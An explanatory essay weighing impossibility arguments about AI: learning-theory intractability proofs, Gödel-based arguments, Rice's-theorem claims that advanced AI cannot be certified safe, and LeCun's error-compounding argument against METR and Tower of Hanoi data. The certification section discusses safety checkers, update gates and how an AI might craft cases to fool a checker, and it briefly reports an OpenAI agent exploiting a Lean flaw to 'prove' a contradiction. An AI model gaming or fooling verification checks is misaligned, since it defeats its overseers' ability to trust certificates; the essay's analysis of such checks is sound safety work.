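Suppose a learner sees the labels of three pictures, each "dark" or "bright", and has to predict the label of a fourth. If every labelling is possible, then for any first three labels, the fourth is dark in one labelling and bright in the other. Every learning method is therefore right half the time, averaged over all 16 labellings. This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, the result that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

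Learning works when a problem has structure and the method's inductive bias suits that structure. A method biased towards rules about total brightness will do well if the labels depend on brightness, but will make extra errors on other labellings. The network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 was a *convolutional* network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture. If it learns to detect ears in one corner, it can detect them in the other corners too. This bias suits photographs because the same object can appear anywhere in them.

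Human behaviour also has structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people write sentences rather than random strings of letters. Ingenia may choose a method with any inductive bias, but the proof requires the method to work on every distribution, which no bias can achieve. Whether some method has a bias that suits *human* behaviour depends on what human behaviour is like, and the proof makes no assumptions about that. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find such a method, but says nobody has shown that finding one is mathematically impossible.

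### Can the proof be repaired?

A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical definition of it. The requirement that a computer can sample the distribution efficiently is far too broad to serve as one, because it also admits distributions in which the "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the output.

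"Human-like" also needs a definition, and the condition that Ingenia's program has to meet is too weak to provide one. If behaviours are strings of text, almost all of them are gibberish, so a random pick is almost never human-like. But a person might say "I don't know" in reply to almost any question, so a program that always printed those words would beat chance by a wide margin. For ordinary questions and answers, the supposedly intractable problem therefore has a trivial solution.

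A more promising repair would identify a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms, so perhaps a full record of their behaviour would include the inputs and outputs of arbitrary algorithms, some of which are impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run *arbitrary* algorithms in their heads. People usually rely on pen and paper, and learning may be much easier if the data include the written steps. They may also use only known algorithms, and the training data could contain the code for those.

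Leaving out the written steps can make the learning problem impossible for uninteresting reasons. Guerzhoy's example is a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message. Neither an AI system nor another person could learn to predict the encrypted text without seeing the pad, so machines would not fall short of human intelligence in this respect. Repairing the proof would require finding human behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning.

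Guerzhoy claims only that the existing proof fails. He has not shown that a machine can learn human behaviour, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

Van Rooij and Guest have continued to rely on their theorem. More recently, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" (artificial general intelligence) through machine learning. In a footnote they grant that AI systems may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks, but say that the theorem rules out human-level performance "in a domain-general sense". Although they were not answering Guerzhoy, the footnote suggests the reply that sorting pictures is a narrow task, while human intelligence is general. The difference is real, but the proof does not use it. Perfect-vs-Chance is about predicting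 a single bit, and none of the six steps depends on how wide a range of situations people can handle. Using the difference would take a new proof, as with Anselm's reply to Gaunilo.

The theorem therefore has a narrower scope, but under the usual assumptions about NP-hard problems, it still refutes the claim that a learning method with enough data can efficiently learn everything.

### But humans exist

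A quicker reply to the theorem is that human-level intelligence already exists. Van Rooij and colleagues can accept this, because they assume from the start that some algorithm generates human behaviour. They deny that possibility in principle makes the project practical, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, "Flying pigs are also possible in principle". They mention evolvability among the claims that formal models can help to assess, but the theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour. Evolution is not a counterexample to it, because natural selection had no humans to sample.

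Children are a better candidate. They learn to behave like people partly by watching people, and it takes them about twenty years. They start with brains shaped by evolution, but Ingenia may use any method, including one with the inductive bias of a brain. However, children also learn by acting and seeing what happens, and a critic would have to show that this makes no difference. Children also only learn to handle situations of the size that people meet, so their success tells us little about how the resources needed for learning grow with *n*.

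Some of the paper's wording is easier to attack. The abstract describes *creating* systems with human-level cognition as intractable, and the paper later says that nobody can automate "the creation of minds". But evolution created minds without anyone directing it. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that a physicalist who thinks the task intractable therefore has two options. One is that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, so the task was tractable after all. The other is that human intelligence was an exponentially unlikely accident, which we observe only because of a selection effect. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such an accident.

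That choice is less clear than he suggests. Someone who accepts the Self-Sampling Assumption can believe in the accident, because on that view our existence is no evidence against it. A third possibility is that the problem is intractable in general, but evolution could solve this one instance of it, given a whole planet and several billion years.

The example of dark and bright pictures avoids all these complications. A machine does the learning, and it learns from samples, which is the method in dispute. The work stays manageable however large the pictures become. There is also no selection effect, because people would still have been here to notice even if machines had failed at the task.

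### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

Lucas and Penrose rely on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules that a program can apply, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that F cannot prove. G is about whole numbers, but it amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

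Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in books from 1989 onwards. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine F can prove exactly the arithmetical statements that a human mathematician can.
2. F cannot prove its own Gödel statement, G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1.
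5. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so no machine can match the mathematician.

Guerzhoy classifies this as a claim about what machines can compute, which is stronger than a claim about what they can learn. The claim still has supporters. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) lists it among the serious challenges to the view that the mind is a computer.

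Critics answered with a parallel case, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can see that it is true and consistently say so, which by the reasoning above gives them a mental power that Lucas lacks. But nobody would conclude that Lucas was less intelligent than other people, since the only difference is that the sentence is about him.

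A defender can reply that the sentence about Lucas refers to itself in ordinary English and depends on a vague idea of consistent assertion, so it resembles the paradoxical "This sentence is false". G is a precise statement of arithmetic, not a paradox. This reply is fair, but critics can build another parallel entirely out of arithmetic. Adding to F the axiom that F is consistent gives a new system, F′, which can prove G even though F cannot. F′ is still a machine, so being able to prove G shows only that the mathematician is not F.

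Lucas's defenders can say that F′ has its own Gödel statement, which the mathematician can again see to be true, and so on for any machine that anyone proposes. But step 3 requires the mathematician to know that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove this conditional statement too. Knowing that a simple system is consistent may be easy, but a system equal to a human mathematician would be enormously complicated. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if the mathematician can prove exactly what F can, the mathematician cannot prove that F is consistent.

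Defenders reply that F must be consistent to model a mathematician, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that 1 = 2, which mathematicians do not believe. But people often hold inconsistent beliefs without drawing every conclusion from them. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms for arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell pointed out that they led to a contradiction, yet Frege had never believed that 1 = 2. A machine could also make mistakes and correct them when someone points them out.

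This argument is *narrowed* too. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind can solve. Lucas and Penrose would have to rule out the second possibility, and nobody has. If the second possibility is true, Gödel's theorem does not prevent machines from equalling human mathematicians. AI systems have recently proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

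## Proofs that advanced AI cannot be certified safe

Some people alarmed about AI also offer impossibility proofs. According to *On Controllability of AI* (2020), even if someone could build a safe AI system, "proving it as such would still be impossible". Arguments for this claim usually rely on Rice's theorem, a result about computer programs that follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem.

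### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and stop, while others run forever. The *halting problem* is to work out, for any program and any input, which of these will happen. Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can solve it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a compact proof, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a program D always answers correctly whether a given program halts on a given input.
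2. Write a program G that takes the text of any program as its input and asks D whether that program halts when it receives its own text.
3. If D answers yes, G runs forever. If D answers no, G halts.
4. Now give G its own text. If D answers that G will halt, G runs forever, and if D answers that G will run forever, G halts.
5. D is wrong about G either way, so D cannot exist.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on a program's behaviour, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never prints the word *attack*" is both semantic and non-trivial. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not semantic, because a long program and a short one can do the same thing. According to *Rice's theorem*, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial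 semantic property.

Pérez-Acle's example is the property of never opening a safe. For any program M and any input, we can write a new program that runs M on that input and opens the safe if M halts. The new program is dangerous exactly when M halts, so a checker that could always tell whether a program is dangerous would solve the halting problem. The general proof works the same way. It compares a program that runs forever and does nothing with a second program, chosen so that only one of the two has the property. We can then write a new program that runs M and behaves like the second program if M halts. Whether the new program has the property depends on whether M halts.

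It can be hard to tell whether a program is safe even when it is short and easy to read. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

### The argument against certification

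An AI system is a program, and safety is a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies to it. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, call the theorem "an ideal tool" for finding limits on AI, and conclude that results of this kind "deny 100%-guarantees for security". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives undecidability as one reason to think that aligning AI with human values is not a solvable problem, but concedes that a worst-case theorem does not make every restricted system hard to verify.

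The fullest recent version is Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). Its static theorem, which covers systems that do not change, is that no procedure can certify the safety of highly capable AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". An infallible procedure never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time.

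If a system can receive unlimited inputs, the static theorem follows from Rice's theorem. But real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state that a particular machine can reach. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this check can take impossibly long, just as nobody can search all of the roughly 10<sup>44</sup> positions in chess. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement holds in *every* finite structure, and infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

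### Compilers and kernels

The argument that advanced AI cannot be certified safe has an exact parallel, which concludes that compilers cannot be certified correct. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a computer can run, and it is correct if the translation always does what the original code specifies.

| Step | Advanced AI | Compilers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An advanced AI is a program. | A compiler is a program. |
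| 2 | Being safe is a non-trivial semantic property. | Translating correctly is a non-trivial semantic property. |
| 3 | No method can decide such a property for every program. | The same premise. |
| 4 | So nobody can prove that an advanced AI is safe. | So nobody can prove that a compiler is correct. |

The conclusion about compilers is false. In 2009 Xavier Leroy described a proof that CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, translates correctly. That same year Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the code of seL4 does what its specification describes. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and what other programs may do. Leroy's proof and Rice's theorem cannot conflict. Leroy checked his proof with the software Coq, since renamed Rocq, and *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026)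 uses the same software to check Rice's theorem.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Even if no single method is right about every program, some method may still be able to prove this program safe. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, call the inference "a misreading of what undecidability is about".

Every checker that never certifies a dangerous program misses some safe program, but it does not follow that some safe program escapes every such checker, just as "every key fails to open some lock" does not imply that some lock has no key. Pérez-Acle gives an example. For any such checker, one can write a program with these instructions: "If this checker certifies me, open the safe. Otherwise, do nothing." If the checker certified the program, the program would open the safe and the checker would have made a mistake. So the checker never certifies it, and the program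 never opens the safe. This reasoning proves that the program is safe, even though the checker misses it.

Kang and Kim add that within any fixed system of axioms, some safe programs cannot be proved safe, for reasons related to Gödel's theorem. This would prevent AI systems from being certified safe only if the systems people want to build are among those programs, and nobody has shown that they are.

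A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Kang and Kim explain that such proofs usually rely on an *invariant*, a fact that is true when the program starts, that no step of the program can make false, and that rules out the dangerous event. Suppose a program has a counter that starts at 0, adds 2 whenever someone presses a key, and opens a safe only if the counter is odd. The counter is always even, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. This proves, without any testing, that the safe stays shut however many times people press a key.

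Automatic checkers exist too. The Linux operating system lets users load small extension programs into its kernel, and a verifier admits only those it can prove safe. The verifier is incomplete, meaning that it also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle also tested methods that certify a program only when the evidence is conclusive, using all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple programming language. The methods certified 98.2% of the programs as safe and were never wrong. These programs are too small to reveal much about AI, but the result shows that certifying nearly all of a large set of programs is compatible with the theorem. An AI system that wanted to fool a checker would produce harder cases. A checker that rejects everything it cannot prove safe would then reject more useful programs, but it would not approve dangerous ones.

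### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita grants much of this. He accepts that a fixed system can in principle be verified at a given moment. He bases his argument on self-modification, because he expects a general AI to keep rewriting its own code, which a kernel does not do. This difference is real, and his second main theorem depends on it, so seL4 as it stood in 2009 does not refute that theorem.

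The theorem concerns a rule that turns each program into its next version. A program *preserves* safety under the rule if it and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and certain other conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it preserves safety. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be. A lasting certificate is then possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he classes as narrow AI.

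This conclusion does not follow from the theorem, as his own example shows. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule removes its answers to every input except 0, so every next version is unsafe. Anyone who knows that a program is safe now can therefore be certain that its next version will be unsafe. It is still undecidable which programs preserve safety, but only because an unsafe program counts as preserving it. Deciding whether a program preserves safety therefore requires finding out whether it is safe now, which is already known in the case the conclusion describes.

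The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the rule treats a program's answer to input 0 as the code of a second program. Before answering input *n*, the next version runs the second program for *n* steps, and gives no answer if the second program has halted by then. The next version answers every input if and only if the second program never halts, so predicting whether safety will survive requires solving the halting problem.

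Even this repaired version is a claim about one method that has to work for every program. The same reasoning would also imply that nobody can keep a kernel verified while changing it, because no algorithm can decide, for every program and every update, whether the update introduces an error. But the developers of seL4 and CompCert have released many new versions since 2009. They add features, revise the proofs to match and run the proof checker again, so the proofs have kept up with the software. The argument from self-modification therefore proves too much as well.

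Gumbau Mezquita objects that a new certificate comes too late, because the decision to allow a change has to come before the change. But a new version exists as code before anyone runs it. The old version can keep running while a checker examines a proof about the new one, and the switch can wait for the result. He discusses a version of this policy in which the system stops after each change until someone has verified it again, and points out that this causes delay and excludes safe changes that nobody manages to prove safe. These drawbacks could be severe for a company racing its competitors, and an AI system might propose far larger and more frequent changes than kernel developers make. But they are practical drawbacks, which the theorem does not measure.

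Developers can also keep part of a system fixed while the rest changes. Suppose that a neural network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a final step changes any number below 0 to 0 and any number above 1 to 1. Even if the developers retrain the network every day, the system's output will never be below 0 or above 1. A certificate guaranteeing this stays valid as the system's behaviour changes, so a system does not have to stop changing to have a lasting certificate. Gumbau Mezquita admits that his theorem does not apply when a system may make only a fixed set of permitted changes, though he says this restriction sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

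He also argues that using one AI to supervise another does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. He overlooks that a simple program can check each step of a proof, even though finding the proof may take great ability. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, build on this difference to propose that even AI systems whose workings nobody understands should have to supply a proof of safety with every action they recommend.

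### AI that always halts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no method can judge arbitrary AI systems. They conclude that developers should build AI from components already proved to have the right properties and make sure that it always halts.

An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, someone could in principle test all 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs. This is infeasible in practice because the number of inputs doubles with every extra bit.

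Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A program called the judge checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system gives a harmless default answer instead. Every output the system gives then has the judge's approval, and this can be proved without understanding the network inside. The filter works only if the network finishes and produces an output. An AI agent that calls a network in a loop might never finish, so they would add a counter that stops it after a set number of steps.

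Gumbau Mezquita answers that this only moves the difficulty. Each finite machine can be checked, but safety across all finite machines remains undecidable, and checking even one machine may take too long. The first objection seems to me irrelevant, because an operator only needs a certificate for the machine in use and later one for its successor. The objection about time is correct for testing every input, but the filter avoids doing that.

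A better objection is that a program's behavior can be undecidable even if the program always halts. For example, a program could receive a number *n*, run a second program for *n* steps and print "alarm" if the second program has halted by then. The first program always halts, but deciding whether any input will make it print "alarm" means solving the halting problem. Decidability also requires a limit on the size of the input, and the networks in Melo and colleagues' example have one. They acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned with human values, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

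*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate that decides whether a self-improving system should adopt a proposed update. It proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject every other update. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The paper describes this as a worst-case result that does not rule out useful gates for restricted settings.

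They also show how to regain the guarantees. The gate considers a limited number of proposals, runs each for a limited time, and adopts one that scores better than the current system in that time, if any does. The trick of running the gate inside the update no longer works, because the gate takes longer to run than each update is allowed. The guarantees cover only behavior within the time limit, so an update that performs well during the test and badly afterwards could still pass.

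Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that always correctly predicts whether a program will open the safe within an hour must spend roughly an hour on some programs. A faster checker would be wrong about a program that runs the checker on itself and then uses the remaining time to do the opposite of what it predicted. In the worst case, then, an infallible check takes about as long as running the program in a sealed environment and watching.

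### Proving things about trained networks

Klein and colleagues designed seL4 with the proof in mind. Networks trained by gradient descent are not designed that way, and nobody fully understands them. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of one common type of neural network is NP-complete. That is another worst-case result, but nobody has yet proved anything close to "will not harm people" about a large language model. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the intuition that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is "most likely impossible". This may be right, but it is a forecast about engineering. Rice's theorem does not support it, since the theorem applies equally to programs that people have already verified.

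Even a finished proof would leave some risk. Kang and Kim list four things that it takes for granted:

- **The checker works.** Lean, a widely used proof checker, recently needed repairs to three flaws that AI testing had uncovered. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a contradiction that Lean accepted as proved.
- **The axioms are consistent.**
- **The formal definition of safety matches what people mean by it.**
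- **The mathematical model matches the real system**, including its hardware and its connections to other machines.

The biggest difference between compilers and AI is that correct translation has an exact mathematical meaning, whereas nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" as a formula. This may be the best reason to doubt that anyone will certify an advanced AI as safe in the full sense of the word. It does not come from Rice's theorem, which assumes that the property already has a precise definition.

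The argument against certification therefore rules out only an automatic checker that always returns the right verdict for every AI system. Developers who want a certificate have to design for one, or use a checker that also rejects some safe systems. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system so that it can be proved safe, and completing the proof before deploying it. AI companies currently train a system and then test it instead, and as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1970, testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

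## The argument that errors on long tasks add up to failure

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has a much shorter argument against language models. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes each token from all the text so far, including its own earlier output. In a talk in July 2023, which the lecture notes *Objective-Driven AI* summarise, LeCun supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with this probability:

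P(correct) = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *e* is 0.01 and *n* is 1,000, this comes to about 0.00004. Better training can reduce *e*, but if *e* stays above some fixed level, a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. LeCun concluded that language models of this kind are doomed. He made the same case at a New York University seminar, where, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, he said, "They cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

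### Programmers make mistakes too

Suppose a programmer makes a mistake in one line out of every 100. By LeCun's formula, the chance of a correct 1,000-line program is also 0.00004. But the seL4 kernel has several thousand lines, and Klein and colleagues proved it correct. Its programmers made mistakes, then found and fixed them.

A language model cannot take back a token the way a programmer can delete a bad line, but this matters only when the first draft has to be final. Otherwise, the model can write that an earlier step was wrong and then give a corrected answer. An AI *agent*, a model that works in a loop with tools such as a text editor, can also rewrite a file and run the program again.

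The formula depends on two premises that are false of programmers and doubtful for AI systems. The first is that errors are independent. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* stresses that a model computes each token from the preceding text, so the chance of an error depends on that text, and errors may come in clusters. Suppose that 1 answer in 10 has mistakes in 10% of its tokens and the other nine have none. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of the answers are correct. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes.

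The second premise is that nobody can repair an error. If the system catches and fixes 99% of its errors, only 1 token in 10,000 remains wrong, and the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer rises from 0.00004 to about 0.90.

LeCun's defenders could reply that *e* was meant to cover only fatal errors. The formula would then be correct, but there would no longer be any reason to think *e* is close to 1%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether it describes systems that check their own work. If a model with recoverable errors fits the data better, Miranda writes, LeCun's argument is "false as a model of the system we actually run". AI systems have since written long proofs of open problems that passed a computer's check, so at least some long answers are correct.

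LeCun's argument therefore holds in a narrower form. A system or person that leaves a constant fraction of errors unrepaired will fail at long enough tasks. Even with 99% of errors repaired, the chance of getting 100,000 tokens right is only about 0.00005. To do tasks ten times as long with the same reliability, the system or person has to cut the unrepaired fraction to a tenth of what it was.

### A half-life for AI agents

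The research organisation METR has the best-known data on how quickly success falls off in practice as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it took a skilled person. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon of the best agents had been doubling about every seven months.

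Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that these results fit a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 16-hour tasks, because each is equivalent to two eight-hour tasks in a row. On this model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes.

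Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can sink the whole, and that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes. This is close to LeCun's picture, with minutes in place of tokens. People did better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, they should have succeeded 0.4% of the time. In fact they were still above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, which seems to be a slip.)

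In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second parameter, *k*. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5 raised to the power (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A constant failure rate means that *k* is 1. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which give these success rates:

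| Task length | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

So agents do better on very long tasks than LeCun's formula predicts, and worse on short ones. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the longest task it could complete 99% of the time would take a person about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds on the constant-rate model. Ord warns that such figures are very uncertain, because another curve fits the data about as well and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher.

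### Bad luck or hard tasks?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of success rate against task length cannot establish that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose that two kinds of task are equally common, and that an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of one kind and never fails at the other. It will complete 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. If it had the same constant failure rate on every task, completing 75% of one-hour tasks would mean completing only 56% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall over time, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

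Repeated attempts at the same tasks suggest that success depends heavily on the task. METR usually runs each task six times. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, all six results would agree on only about 3% of tasks. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. For those tasks, failure seems to depend on what the task requires and not on an accumulation of random errors.

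A long task can also be harder from the start, before any errors have accumulated, which LeCun's formula leaves out. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many, and compared accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time, and much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the model had to read in the prompt.

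### The newest measurements

LeCun's argument would matter most if *e* had stopped falling. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twelve times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. On Ord's original model, that means the failure rate per minute had fallen to a twelfth of its earlier level. Better recovery from mistakes is probably part of the reason. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas an early GPT-4 tended to repeat what had not worked.

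The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Human time also doesn't measure difficulty uniformly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

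METR's original tasks also have answers that a program can check, which makes mistakes easier to notice and repair. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), covers longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models lag on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

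Results from inside AI companies are less impressive than the benchmarks. Extrapolating METR's trend gives an 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, of 26.7 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares this with the companies' own data on research work, and his ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. At a constant failure rate, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should complete 80% of 50-minute ones. If the two OpenAI figures describe similar work, agents fail at short tasks far more often than a constant rate predicts, so accumulated errors cannot be the whole explanation.

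### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), which many people read as proof that AI models do not really reason. The researchers compared models that write out long reasoning before they answer with similar models that do not. The pairs included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without "thinking", and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They were tested on four kinds of puzzle, each in a range of sizes. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, on medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero.

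The most famous of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks, one at a time, from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *N* disks, you move the top *N* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the *N* − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *N* disks take 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, 10 take 1,023, and 15 take 32,767. The models handled small towers well, but their accuracy had collapsed by about 10 disks.

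LeCun's formula fits this test better than it fits most work, because a single illegal move makes the answer wrong and the model has no board to look at. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however large the tower is, it will solve 73% of puzzles with 5 disks, 28% with 7, and 0.003% with 10. We should therefore expect a sudden collapse even if the model's ability stays the same, so the collapse alone is poor evidence that reasoning breaks down at a certain size.

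Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models began to write less reasoning near the point of collapse, although they had room for more. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt did not help much. These findings are harder to explain by a constant rate of slips, though carrying out a thousand moves without a slip is difficult even for someone who knows the algorithm.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen produced with Claude Opus doing most of the writing, blamed the tests for the models' failures. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the study counted the models as failing them. This is a plain mistake, but it affects only one of the four kinds of puzzle. The *Comment* also objects that the models ran out of space to write their answers, and that the tests could not distinguish "reasoning from typing". At ten tokens per move, a solution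 to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, and the study allowed 64,000. But a solution with 10 disks takes only about 10,000, so the limit does not explain why the models had already failed there.

Later retests support parts of both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers left out the impossible ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around 8 disks, even when they could solve it in stages.

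Elliot Meyerson and colleagues then used a small language model to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They gave the model the rule and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and repeated each question until one answer led the vote by a set margin. If each vote is wrong 1% of the time and the winner needs a lead of three, the wrong move wins only about once in a million decisions, assuming that errors are independent. LeCun's argument that errors accumulate needs the same assumption, but independent errors are easy to outvote. The method fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. The researchers also supplied the rule, so the experiment tested whether the system could follow it.

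### When "humans fail too" is a fair answer

Many critics of the Apple study replied that people could not list 1,023 moves in their heads either. This is a fair answer to the claim that anything that fails at a long puzzle cannot reason. People can reason, so if they fail under the same conditions, they are a counterexample.

A fair comparison would give people pencil and paper, since the models could write tens of thousands of tokens. At five seconds a move, a person who knew the rule could write out the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks in 85 minutes, and a careful person might well get it right. With 15 disks it would take 45 hours, and hardly anyone would finish without a mistake. The study didn't test people, but these estimates make the reply that people would fail too convincing for 15 disks and less so for 10, where the models first collapsed.

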